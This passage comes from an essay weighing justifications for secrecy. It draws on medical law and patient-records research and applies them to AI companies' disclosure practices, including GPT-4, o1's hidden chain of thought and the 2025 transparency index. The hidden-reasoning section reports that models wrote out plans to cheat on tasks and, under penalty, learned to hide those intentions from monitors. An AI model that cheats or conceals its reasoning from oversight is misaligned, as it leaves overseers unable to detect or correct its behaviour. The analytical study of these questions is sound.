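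### How courts narrowed therapeutic privilege

Under therapeutic privilege, a doctor withholds information from a patient in order to help that patient. Doctors have long done this. The Hippocratic writings advise physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's condition, warning that many patients have got worse after hearing it.

The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine. Spence did not mention that about one per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. Canterbury's mother testified that when she asked about the danger, Spence told her the operation was no more serious than any other. Canterbury was paralysed after the operation and a fall from his hospital bed. At the trial, Spence said that disclosing the risk would have been unwise.

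The judges held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to go ahead. They allowed an exception where disclosure would make a patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, would hinder the treatment, or might cause psychological damage. But they feared the exception "might devour the disclosure rule itself", because a doctor could say of almost any risk that it was better for the patient not to know. So they ruled that a doctor may not stay silent to stop a patient from refusing treatment the doctor thinks the patient needs. Even when telling the patient would be dangerous, the doctor might have to tell a close relative.

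The court also held that although the patient must prove his case overall, a doctor who claims the privilege must first present evidence for it, partly because he is usually the only person who has any. There was no evidence that Canterbury was emotionally fragile, and no apparent reason to keep the risk from his mother. A jury, not Spence, had to decide whether his silence had been reasonable.

British judges took longer to reach the same position. In the 1985 case of *Sidaway*, the House of Lords largely left disclosure to the medical profession's own standards, although the judges gave different reasons. Doctors did have to answer truthfully if a patient asked about risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court called this reliance on patients' questions "profoundly unsatisfactory", because patients who know nothing about the risks most need the information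 but don't know what to ask. Pozen makes the same complaint about deep secrets in government.

Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was expecting a large baby. In a vaginal birth, there was a risk of about 9 or 10 per cent that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, an emergency for both mother and child. The risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm was about 1 in 500, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death was much smaller. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about these risks. McLellan said in court that diabetic women who were told about the shoulder risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was usually against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

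The UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery. It accepted that doctors are the experts on how likely a complication is, but said that deciding whether to tell the patient about it is not a matter of medical expertise. Two equally skilled doctors might disclose different amounts because one respected patients more. Patients could also now look up a good deal of medical information themselves, so the law should not treat them as incapable of understanding it. The judges conceded that some people would rather not know, and said a doctor need not give the details to someone who has made that clear.

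In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court kept an exception, known as therapeutic privilege, for doctors who reasonably believe that disclosing a risk would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health". But it warned doctors not to use the exception to stop a patient from making a choice they disagree with, which was the obstetrician Dr McLellan's reason for withholding a risk. Some legal scholars would abolish the exception, because English law has other ways to protect people who cannot decide for themselves. *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (Hadskis, 2018) argues that the privilege may be necessary in exceptional cases, but that courts must strictly limit it to protect patients' self-determination and their trust in doctors.

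These cases distinguish two reasons a doctor might give for withholding information. One is that the information itself would injure the patient, and the other is that the patient would use it to make a bad choice. Courts still accept the first reason in limited circumstances but almost never accept the second. The usual argument for hiding which phrases bring up a helpline is of the second kind, since the company fears that users will avoid those phrases. Any argument for rerouting sensitive chats silently because users would object if they knew is also of the second kind. A company can offer one excuse that McLellan could not, which is that a person in crisis may be unable to decide rationally at that moment. But that excuse applies only to that person at that time, and the company withholds the information from everyone.

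### The American rule on patients' records

American law also gives patients a right to see their own records. The hospital or doctor must justify any refusal, and cannot require the patient to explain why she wants them.

HHS's *Under what circumstances may a covered entity deny an individual's request*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the main safety ground for refusing. A licensed professional must judge that access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else, as when a suicidal patient might kill herself after reading something in her file. It is not enough that the patient might be upset or fail to understand, or that harm is merely possible. The department expects such refusals to be extremely rare. (A therapist's separately kept psychotherapy notes fall outside the right altogether.)

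A provider that refuses must explain why in writing and in plain language, release the rest of the record where possible, and tell the patient how to complain. She can have a professional who took no part in the decision review it. The old rule gave the provider 30 days to reply, and a new one, issued in November 2026, gives it 15 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).

Since 2021 a second set of rules has stopped providers and health-software companies from interfering with electronic records without good reason. The text is in eCFR's *Title 45*, the government's online version of its health regulations. It includes a "preventing harm" exception, which covers a provider only if it meets every condition that applies:

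- It reasonably believes that withholding will substantially reduce a risk of harm.
- It withholds no more than is necessary to reduce that risk.
- A professional who has treated this patient has judged the risk for her individually, unless the problem is corrupt or mismatched data.
- The harm is of a recognised type, which for a patient's own record normally means danger to life or physical safety.
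- It respects any right the patient has to a review.
- It follows a written policy based on relevant expertise, or makes a decision based on the facts of the case.

The harm does not have to be imminent, according to *Will the Preventing Harm Exception cover practices interfering with a patient's access* (2021) from ONC, the federal office that oversees health records technology. Emotional harm can count in some other situations. For example, ONC's *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize* includes it in the "substantial harm" that may justify withholding a record from a patient's representative. The threshold is therefore higher for withholding a record from the patient herself than from someone else.

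The conditions closely match premises 1 and 5 of the protective argument, that publication would enable serious harm and that no narrower withholding would be enough. A nearby exception for security is even closer to what AI companies argue. According to the eCFR, a practice that blocks access for security reasons must be tailored to a specific risk. A provider without a suitable written policy must determine in each case that the practice is necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access.

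A user has no claim to see an AI company's rules or classifiers comparable to a patient's claim to see her medical record, but she has a stronger claim to information about herself. One example is the novelist whose violent scenes set off a scan and who never learns that a member of staff read them. Under rules like those for medical records, the company would have to tell her unless somebody had judged that telling this particular user would endanger someone. It could still withhold the information while it investigated a real threat.

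### What happened when patients read their doctors' notes

Rules of this kind assume that most patients can safely read what doctors write about them. Many doctors doubted this, and in 2010 researchers began a year-long trial called OpenNotes to test it. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial, which took place at a Boston hospital, a mostly rural health system in Pennsylvania and a Seattle hospital that serves many poor patients. After each visit, patients got an electronic link to the note their primary care doctor had written about them.

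Of the 113 doctors who started, 105 finished. During the year, 13,564 of their patients had at least one note to read, and 11,155 opened at least one. The share who did so was above 80 per cent in Boston and Pennsylvania but only 47 per cent in Seattle, where patients were new to the website and many had no computer of their own.

Before the trial, the researchers asked doctors what they expected, including some in Boston and Pennsylvania who had declined to take part. Afterwards they asked the participants what had happened.

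| Doctors who expected or reported | Declined, before the trial | Took part, before | Took part, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer visits, Boston | 58% | 23% | 3% |
| Longer visits, Pennsylvania | 71% | 32% | 5% |
| Less candid notes, Boston | 75% | 33% | 28% |
| Less candid notes, Pennsylvania | 61% | 32% | 9% |
| Changes to what they wrote about mental health, Boston | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| Changes to what they wrote about mental health, Pennsylvania | 69% | 27% | 27% |

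The fear of extra work was mostly wrong. Patients sent no more messages than before, and some doctors wondered whether the trial had started. None of the doctors in Boston and Pennsylvania chose to stop when the year ended, though about a fifth had said in the survey that they would prefer to.

Nearly all patients wanted to keep their access to the notes. Of the 5,219 who had opened a note and answered the survey, 77 to 87 per cent, depending on the site, felt more in control of their care. Among those taking medicines, 60 to 78 per cent said they took them more reliably. About a third had concerns about privacy. Only 1 to 8 per cent said the notes had confused, worried or offended them, but 42 per cent of doctors in Pennsylvania thought patients worried more after reading.

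The worry about candour was partly justified, at least in Boston. Some doctors left out possible diagnoses that they meant to consider at the next visit, or stopped writing themselves reminders about sensitive matters. Others wrote "body mass index" instead of "obesity". The researchers did not read the notes and could not judge whether the changes affected anyone's treatment. Bluntness sometimes helped, as when one patient joined Weight Watchers after reading the description "mildly obese" in the notes.

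Delbanco and colleagues acknowledge the trial's weaknesses. The doctors had volunteered, and the table shows that those who refused expected more trouble. There was no control group. Only 41 per cent of the patients with notes completed the survey, and contented people may have been more likely to answer. If 5 per cent of the respondents who had opened notes were worried by them, and worry was three times as common among the 5,936 patients who opened notes but did not answer, the overall rate would be about 10 per cent. That is twice the reported figure but still far short of a majority.

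The trial's choice of patients is a bigger problem for anyone studying protective secrecy. Doctors in Boston and Pennsylvania could exclude individual patients, and they excluded 297. The Seattle hospital left out 1,023 people, mainly because they had a major mental illness, misused drugs or alcohol, or both. The trial is good evidence that ordinary patients can cope with reading their notes, but it hardly tested whether the patients doctors feared for most could do so.

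### Mental health notes and immediate test results

The three health systems later let patients read notes from nearly all their clinicians. For *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, researchers invited 136,815 patients to take a survey, and about 22 per cent responded. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* reports that, in a survey of over 22,000 patients, between 3 and 5 per cent were very confused or more anxious. The same paper reports finding no case in which sharing notes had harmed a patient. That is reassuring, though a patient who was badly upset might have stopped coming.

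Clinicians also mostly accepted the practice. In *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, 74 per cent agreed it was a good idea. Mental health staff have been more cautious. In the survey reported in *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, only about 6 per cent of psychiatric staff thought that patients who read their notes took better care of themselves, and 8 per cent thought they were more likely to take their medicine. Almost a quarter thought patients felt more in control. These are guesses by staff, many of whom had never heard a patient mention the notes. They are weak evidence of harm, but they suggest that the benefits found in primary care may not carry over to psychiatry.

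Test results are a harder case, because a patient can learn from a single line that she has cancer. American rules effectively require providers to release most results as soon as they are ready. ONC's *Would the Preventing Harm Exception cover a "blanket" several day delay* (2021) rejects a general delay to let doctors look first, since that would hold back routine results along with the dangerous ones. A doctor who orders a test can still decide in advance to withhold the result from a particular patient if seeing it would physically endanger that patient or someone else.

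In October 2025 AMGA, an American association of medical groups, asked the government to recognise emotional harm and allow short delays for results such as cancer tests. In TechTarget's *Do information blocking, test result rules hurt patients?*, its director of regulatory affairs, Darryl Drevna, describes patients learning of life-altering diagnoses while queuing at an airport, or early on a Friday evening when no doctor was available until Monday. Some patients left emergency departments against medical advice after misreading a result, and others went to one unnecessarily. These reports come from AMGA's members and show that such harm occurs, but not how often.

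Patients seem to want the results anyway. In a 2023 survey of 8,139 patients by Bryan Steitz and colleagues, 96 per cent preferred to see their results immediately, even if their doctor had not yet seen them. About 17 per cent of those with abnormal results worried more after seeing them, compared with 5 per cent of those with normal ones. Immediate access therefore harms a minority of patients, but most would still risk it.

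One solution is to ask each patient. ONC allows a doctor to withhold results for an agreed time if the patient has requested it. Several states have gone further by passing their own laws on delaying results, and Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the requestor preferences exception* discusses how these laws relate to the federal ban on blanket delays.

An AI company could learn more about its users in a few weeks than OpenNotes learned about patients in a year. If the company believes people in distress will stop talking once they know a safeguard has been triggered, it could tell a randomly chosen half of them and compare how many in each half keep talking, seek help or complain. The company would need ethical advice and a way to stop the test early if people came to harm. Doctors' forecasts about workload were badly wrong, so a company's untested forecast about its users deserves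 only modest weight.

### Protected reviews of medical errors

The doctors who softened their notes illustrate a general drawback of openness: people write less frankly when outsiders will read what they write. This is the basis of hospitals' strongest argument for secrecy. If a nurse gives ten times the right dose because two bottles look alike, the hospital needs her to report the mistake so that it can change the bottles, but she may keep quiet if her report could be used against her in court.

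The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tries to protect such reports. A hospital collects them and sends them to a patient safety organisation, a government-registered outside body that gathers reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Lawyers in a malpractice suit generally can't obtain the reports or the analysis, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals them can be fined. There are a few exceptions, including one for criminal cases after a judge has examined the material in private.

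The Act protects the review but not the underlying facts. The patient and her lawyer can still see her medical record, and a hospital cannot make it secret by putting a copy in the review file. The patient can find out that she received ten times the correct dose, but not that the nurse told the reviewers about being exhausted.

It is difficult to show that legal protection makes staff more candid. The most encouraging example comes from aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, and the system has received well over a million reports. Hospitals have done less well. In 2012 the health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harm suffered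 by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, often because staff had not thought they should report the event. Secrecy cannot correct that misunderstanding, though training might. In a later survey by the inspector general, 80 per cent of the hospitals that worked with a patient safety organisation said its feedback had helped to prevent harm, but that is the hospitals' own opinion.

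Many health systems also require hospitals to tell patients when something has gone wrong. Since 2014, a duty of candour in English law has required hospitals to promptly tell seriously harmed patients what they know, apologise, and follow up in writing. Hospitals long feared that telling patients would lead to lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting its mistakes and offering compensation in the early 2000s. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported that new claims there had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but it did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospitals had expected.

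An AI company could divide information about its incidents in the same way. It would tell users affected by a failed safeguard what failed, when, and what it meant for them, but keep its engineers' frank discussion of the causes private. Anthropic took roughly this approach when it described the gap in its contractor monitoring, but it completely redacted another incident in the same report, withholding the facts as well.

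The 2005 Act gives hospitals legal protection when they report their mistakes to an outside body, which can then warn other hospitals about the two bottles. Such warnings were the main benefit the Act was meant to provide, and a company that keeps its reviews entirely to itself makes them impossible. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap partly to warn others.

### Secret test questions

Psychologists keep test questions secret because seeing them in advance can make a patient's score misleading. A word-list memory test, for example, works only if the patient has never studied the list. If she has, a high score may hide an injury, and her doctor could send her home without treatment. Publishers therefore sell such tests only to qualified buyers, and the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to make reasonable efforts to keep them secure.

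Scale AI keeps some of its safety prompts private for a similar reason. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and a tester publishes a test of 200 such requests. If half of them get into the training data for the model's next version, it may learn to refuse those 100 every time while still refusing only 80 per cent of the rest. Its score would then rise to 90 per cent, halving the reported failure rate, even though the model is no safer with new requests. Developers can cause this without cheating, because they collect enormous quantities of text from the web. A contaminated model gives misleading results to everyone who tests it, whereas a patient who reads a test online spoils only her own result.

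Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. In 1979 New York passed a law requiring testing companies to release the questions and answers from university admission tests after students had taken them. Two years later Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, showed that the official answer to a geometry question on a national exam was wrong, and about 240,000 students got higher scores. Releasing the questions could not spoil that exam because students had already taken it, though the testing company had to write new ones. An AI tester could likewise publish each set of questions after replacing it.

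Sometimes test questions are withheld so that they can be used again. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, also from 1979, workers at an electricity company had failed an aptitude test for better jobs, and their union wanted the questions and answer sheets to see whether the test was fair. The US Supreme Court ruled that the labour board should not have ordered the company to give them directly to the union, because leaks could have made the test useless. An administrative judge had earlier proposed giving them to a psychologist chosen by the union, who could have checked the test without revealing it to future candidates.

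This precedent gives AI companies only limited support, because psychologists hide the questions from the person who takes the test. When a company writes a secret evaluation and runs it on its own model, the organisation being tested has the questions and the public does not. The company could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and nobody outside could tell. Secrecy would protect the test only if an outside body held at least some of the questions and kept them from the developer.

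Keeping a test's questions secret does not require keeping everything else about the test secret. Publishers of psychological tests issue manuals that explain what a test measures, whom they tried it on and how much scores vary from one sitting to the next. An AI company could do the same. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon are a partial exception, since a question or its correct answer may be dangerous in itself. Those items may have to stay secret long after the test is retired, even though publishing them would no longer distort its results.

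## Telling a protective reason from a pretext

A company that keeps its safety tests private may be right that publishing them would spoil them, but it may also be glad that nobody can check its scores. Protecting the tests is a justification, meaning a reason that would make the secrecy acceptable, but the motive, meaning the reason the company actually chose secrecy, may be to avoid scrutiny. A stated reason is a pretext if it was not the motive, even if it is a good reason.

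Suppose a company refuses to publish the score at which its biology classifier blocks a request, saying that attackers would use it. Its managers actually fear that customers would learn how many harmless questions the classifier blocks. The stated reason is a pretext, but attackers might still use the score, so the secrecy may be justified anyway. A sincere reason can also be wrong, as the Air Force's may have been in *Reynolds*.

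In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered whether the evidence could support a decision separately from whether the stated reason was the real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law. The court held that the evidence before him could support asking the question. But he had made up his mind long before the Justice Department requested the data, and his staff had looked for an agency willing to make the request. The court found that his stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back to him.

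A company's motive for secrecy matters even when the secrecy is justified. Managers who are hiding an embarrassment will probably keep hiding it after the danger has passed, and they may give the same reason again when it is false. Outsiders also have to rely on what a company tells them about dangers they can't inspect, so they need to know how far they can trust it.

Most decisions have more than one motive. It helps to ask whether the company would have withheld the information if it had gained nothing by doing so, and whether it would have withheld it without any danger. If the answer to the first is yes, the safety reason is genuine, no matter how much the company profits. Outsiders can only guess at the answers for Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, which slow both dangerous developers and ordinary competitors.

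### Five signs

Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can compare a company's reasons with its conduct.

One test is whether the withheld item matches the stated hazard. A company that cites bioweapons as its reason for not publishing its data centres' water use needs to explain the connection. The test can mislead, because a harmless fact sometimes reveals a sensitive one. Water use gives a clue to electricity use, which gives a clue to computing power. A mismatch can also come from an overcautious but honest blanket rule, such as a lawyer's advice to publish nothing about training.

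Outsiders can also check whether rivals have published the same item without causing harm. This is good evidence against the safety reason only if the rival's system is about as dangerous, since the developer of a small model can safely publish things that the developer of a much stronger model perhaps should not. Harm may also be slow to appear or hard to trace. Someone who used a published training method to build a dangerous model would be unlikely to reveal where the method came from.

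A reason that changes under questioning is suspicious too, and American courts treat an employer's shifting explanations for firing someone as evidence of pretext. But people also change their explanations because they have learned something or because a longer interview draws out a fuller answer, while a careful liar will stick to one story.

Selective use of a safety reason can also suggest a pretext. A company might refuse to publish how often its safeguards fail, saying that any detail about a dangerous model helps attackers, while advertising in detail how well the same model breaks into computers. The two disclosures may really differ, so a critic has to compare what an attacker would learn from each. A safety reason is more credible when the company acts on it even at the expense of its own business. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it turned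 away paying customers, which a company using safety only as an excuse would have little reason to do.

Finally, the company may refuse to let any outsider check its reason. A company that believes its own reason usually has little to lose by showing the item to one trusted reviewer, though it could have honest grounds to refuse, such as a duty to protect a source or a real risk of leaks. A company that allows a check may have picked a friendly reviewer. Even a strict reviewer can confirm only that the danger is real, which would justify withholding the item but wouldn't show that safety was the company's motive.

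Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own. Suppose someone thinks that 30 per cent of companies' safety reasons are pretexts, and that a certain sign accompanies 60 per cent of pretexts and 30 per cent of honest reasons. Seeing the sign should raise her estimate that a particular reason is a pretext to about 46 per cent. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to about 63 per cent if the two were independent, but often they aren't. For example, a nervous legal department can both withhold information that poorly matches the stated reason and refuse outside review, even when nobody is lying.

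### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released them in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its paper on GPT-2 had given the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from the start. Whether or not the fear was reasonable, OpenAI mainly withheld what it called dangerous, and it stopped withholding it when the evidence didn't support the fear.

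Four years later OpenAI did almost the reverse, giving the public access to GPT-4 while withholding how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction or training method. It cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons.

Withholding technical details such as GPT-4's parameter count makes little sense as a precaution against misuse of GPT-4 itself, since a swindler using the chatbot gains nothing from knowing them. It makes more sense as a precaution against somebody building an equally powerful model without safeguards. But in 2023 anyone with the money and chips to do that was also a potential competitor, so safety and competition were both reasons to keep the same facts from the same few organisations.

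The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding information (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). In April, an interviewer at Stanford asked him whether safety or money had led OpenAI to stop sharing its models. He replied that the field was still in "the competitive phase", and that safety would become the obvious reason as models grew more capable (Stanford eCorner, *Inside OpenAI*, 2023, transcript).

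The report had listed the two reasons without ranking them, so OpenAI did change its emphasis under questioning, but it became more candid. Sutskever's answers suggest that OpenAI would have withheld the details even without any danger, and leave it doubtful that safety alone would have been enough in 2023. Safety was probably not a pretext in the strict sense, because OpenAI had openly named competition as well, but someone who read only the report could still have given safety too much weight.

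OpenAI's reason for withholding its training data is more doubtful. Some people suspected that it was hiding the data to avoid copyright suits. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether the data definitely contained no pirated material. His silence proves little, because a lawyer might have advised it whatever the truth was. Withholding the data also reduced safety. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose buyers do not know whether it ever trained in snow.

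OpenAI said it would give technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This outside check would go further than a safety test, because the advisers would judge whether the secrecy was justified. But OpenAI would choose the advisers and could ignore their advice. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but told Vincent that individual companies should not make these decisions alone.

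Sutskever also predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI is unwise. But in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download, OpenAI's chief executive said the company was on the wrong side of history on openness, and he favoured the idea of publishing more of its research (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). A safety reason that weakens just when openness starts to win customers looks commercial. A kinder reading is that DeepSeek's release had made similar knowledge available to everyone, so premise 2 no longer held for some of OpenAI's secrets.

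Another test is whether a developer keeps withholding information after it stops being dangerous. Models that anyone can download surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so its size and training method can no longer help anyone build something unusually dangerous. If safety had been the only reason for withholding these details, there would be no reason to withhold them now.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI showed users the model's summary of this written work, called a chain of thought, and withheld the original. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

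The protective reason for hiding a model's reasoning is monitoring. A company can read the reasoning for signs that, for example, the model is manipulating a user, but this works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. If training penalises objectionable reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, so the company must not train the reasoning to look acceptable. The reasoning may then contain things that break the company's rules, and OpenAI did not want users to see them.

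There is evidence for the earlier steps. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its models often said plainly in their reasoning that they meant to cheat on a task, and that a second model could flag this. When training strongly penalised such thoughts, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

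The last step is weaker, because monitoring requires that the company leave the reasoning alone, which it could do while letting people read it. A company whose users can read objectionable reasoning might plausibly come under pressure to train it away, but this concern would not apply to researchers who agreed to keep the text private. OpenAI also printed several of o1-preview's raw chains of thought in its announcement to show how well the model reasoned. This is only a mild case of selective use, since a few chosen samples carry less risk than millions of unread ones.

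The commercial reason is easier to follow. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning, because a developer who runs a complicated prompt can't see how the model dealt with it. DeepSeek soon showed how useful such reasoning is for training. Its R1 model displayed its full chain of thought, and smaller models that the company trained on R1's output became much better at mathematics.

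However, hiding the reasoning may not stop such copying. Fortune (2025) pointed out that o1's visible answers were also laid out step by step, which could be enough to help train a rival model.

By 2026 American companies and officials were describing distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one. OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported in February. In April Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited documents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in testimony to a House committee. The same month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objected in a memo that foreign copies could undercut American products and that the copiers could deliberately strip out the security protocols, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

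The second objection is a real safety reason, but it covers less than the first. A copy without safeguards is dangerous only to the extent that it has inherited dangerous abilities. If a rival copies a model's skill at tax returns, the original developer loses money but the public is not harmed. A company concerned only with safety might therefore hide the model's reasoning on biology and hacking and show the rest, although this would not fully remove the danger, because general skill at reasoning also helps with biology. The company could still state its reason for keeping each secret.

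Little has changed since 2024. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep their models' raw reasoning private and that ChatGPT's users see only summaries. He thinks the companies have a good reason, because the reasoning may contain sensitive information that the model would otherwise not share. OpenAI made one large exception in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models and let developers read their full reasoning, though it advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered. Neither model was OpenAI's strongest, so the exception is consistent with both the safety reason and the commercial one.

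The monitoring reason has also had an outside check. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during some training of recent models, it had accidentally let the programs that scored the models' work read the reasoning, which it had said it must avoid. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Outsiders who saw only summaries could hardly have discovered OpenAI's mistake. By admitting it and inviting criticism, OpenAI gave some evidence that it takes the monitoring reason seriously. It has also admitted the commercial motive each time it has explained the policy, so "pretext" is the wrong word, though nobody outside the company can say whether it would show the reasoning if rivals could not use it.

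### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual cases can't show how much of the industry's secrecy might have a security reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each recording whether a developer had published a particular piece of information. Thirty-four concerned what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards.

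Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The index's average score was only 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how their models are used and what impact they have. The table gives the average score in each area and a rough judgement of what security might justify withholding.

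| Area | Average score | What security might cover | What it would hardly cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its data | 31% | Which websites it copies, since someone could plant text there | Data workers' pay |
| What the data contains | 15% | Enough detail to rebuild the dataset | The mix of languages |
| Computing power | 26% | The amount and type, which might help someone build a similar model | Water use and carbon emissions |
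| Use | 25% | Very little | How much people use the model, and in which countries |
| Impact | 29% | Some government contracts | Which products contain the model |

These five areas, the most secretive, contain 38 indicators. A generous reader might find a security reason to withhold about eight of them, roughly a fifth: the main public datasets, the web crawler, instructions for rebuilding the data, two measures of computing power, the hardware, the supplier of computing power, and government contracts. Even for these, a general answer would often do no harm, and nine of the 13 companies already name their supplier.

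Wan and colleagues suggest reasons other than safety for withholding information. Copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Companies may see computing power as a competitive advantage. They also attract customers by publishing evidence of what their models can do, but could invite lawsuits by publishing evidence of risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. That information would help readers spot inflated scores and would be of no obvious use to an attacker.

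One of the index's indicators also directly tests whether secrecy matches the hazard. Companies earn the point by disclosing enough about how they prevent theft of their models, a topic that seems sensitive. Eight companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which Wan and colleagues say had cited security as grounds for withholding other items. The researchers think disclosing this much detail reduces security little, if at all. It is odd for a company to describe how it protects its model and then call less sensitive facts too dangerous to publish, though each of those other items would need its own examination.

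IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business, but not that the leading laboratories could do so as safely. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of the strongest models, and it sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most. One would expect this pattern whether developers were hiding dangerous knowledge or valuable knowledge.

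The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 should also be interpreted with care. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators for the first time that year and made several of them stricter. Fifty-five were new and only nine stayed the same. Four companies joined the index, all with low scores, and without them the average would have been about 49. Of the companies asked to report on themselves, only 30 per cent agreed, down from 74 per cent.

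Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. These drops are too large to attribute to stricter questions without further evidence.

The index records what companies published, not why they withheld the rest. A company could score zero because it feared terrorists, feared a lawsuit or had no interest in publishing. Wan and colleagues report some of the excuses that companies gave for not taking part. One company said it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy, none of which is a safety reason.

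### Late and missing documents in 2025

Some of the most criticised gaps in documentation in 2025 involved no protective reason. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without a model card, its name for a system card, explaining that the release was experimental. It published a short one about three weeks later. Stanford HAI notes that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

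Google and OpenAI gave reasons about timing and category, and neither claimed that publication would help anyone do harm, so it would be a mistake to call these reasons pretexts. That claim would have been hard to defend, because both companies had published similar documents for other models, and Google soon published this one.

Outsiders could also judge these reasons, which they often can't do when a company cites a danger it keeps secret. Anyone could see that Google was already offering its "experimental" model to the public, and could compare GPT-4.1 with its rivals on ordinary tests. The comparison would have supported OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because stronger models existed, including OpenAI's own. But it would not have shown that GPT-4.1 was safe, because a weaker model can still have new faults, and users had no system card to check for them.

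## Redaction, regulators and outside reviewers

Anyone could judge Google's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, because anyone could use the model. A company that cites a hidden danger asks readers for more trust, because they cannot see what is supposed to be dangerous. Premise 5 of the protective argument concerns whether the company could hide less of it, and premise 4 concerns whether somebody else could check what stays hidden.

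### Five ways to withhold less

Suppose a developer writes in a draft safety report that its biology classifier missed 12 of 200 dangerous test requests, that nine of the 12 were disguised in the same way, and that retraining cut the misses to two. An attacker would want to know how the requests were disguised, while customers and regulators mostly need the numbers. The developer has at least five alternatives to deleting the whole passage.

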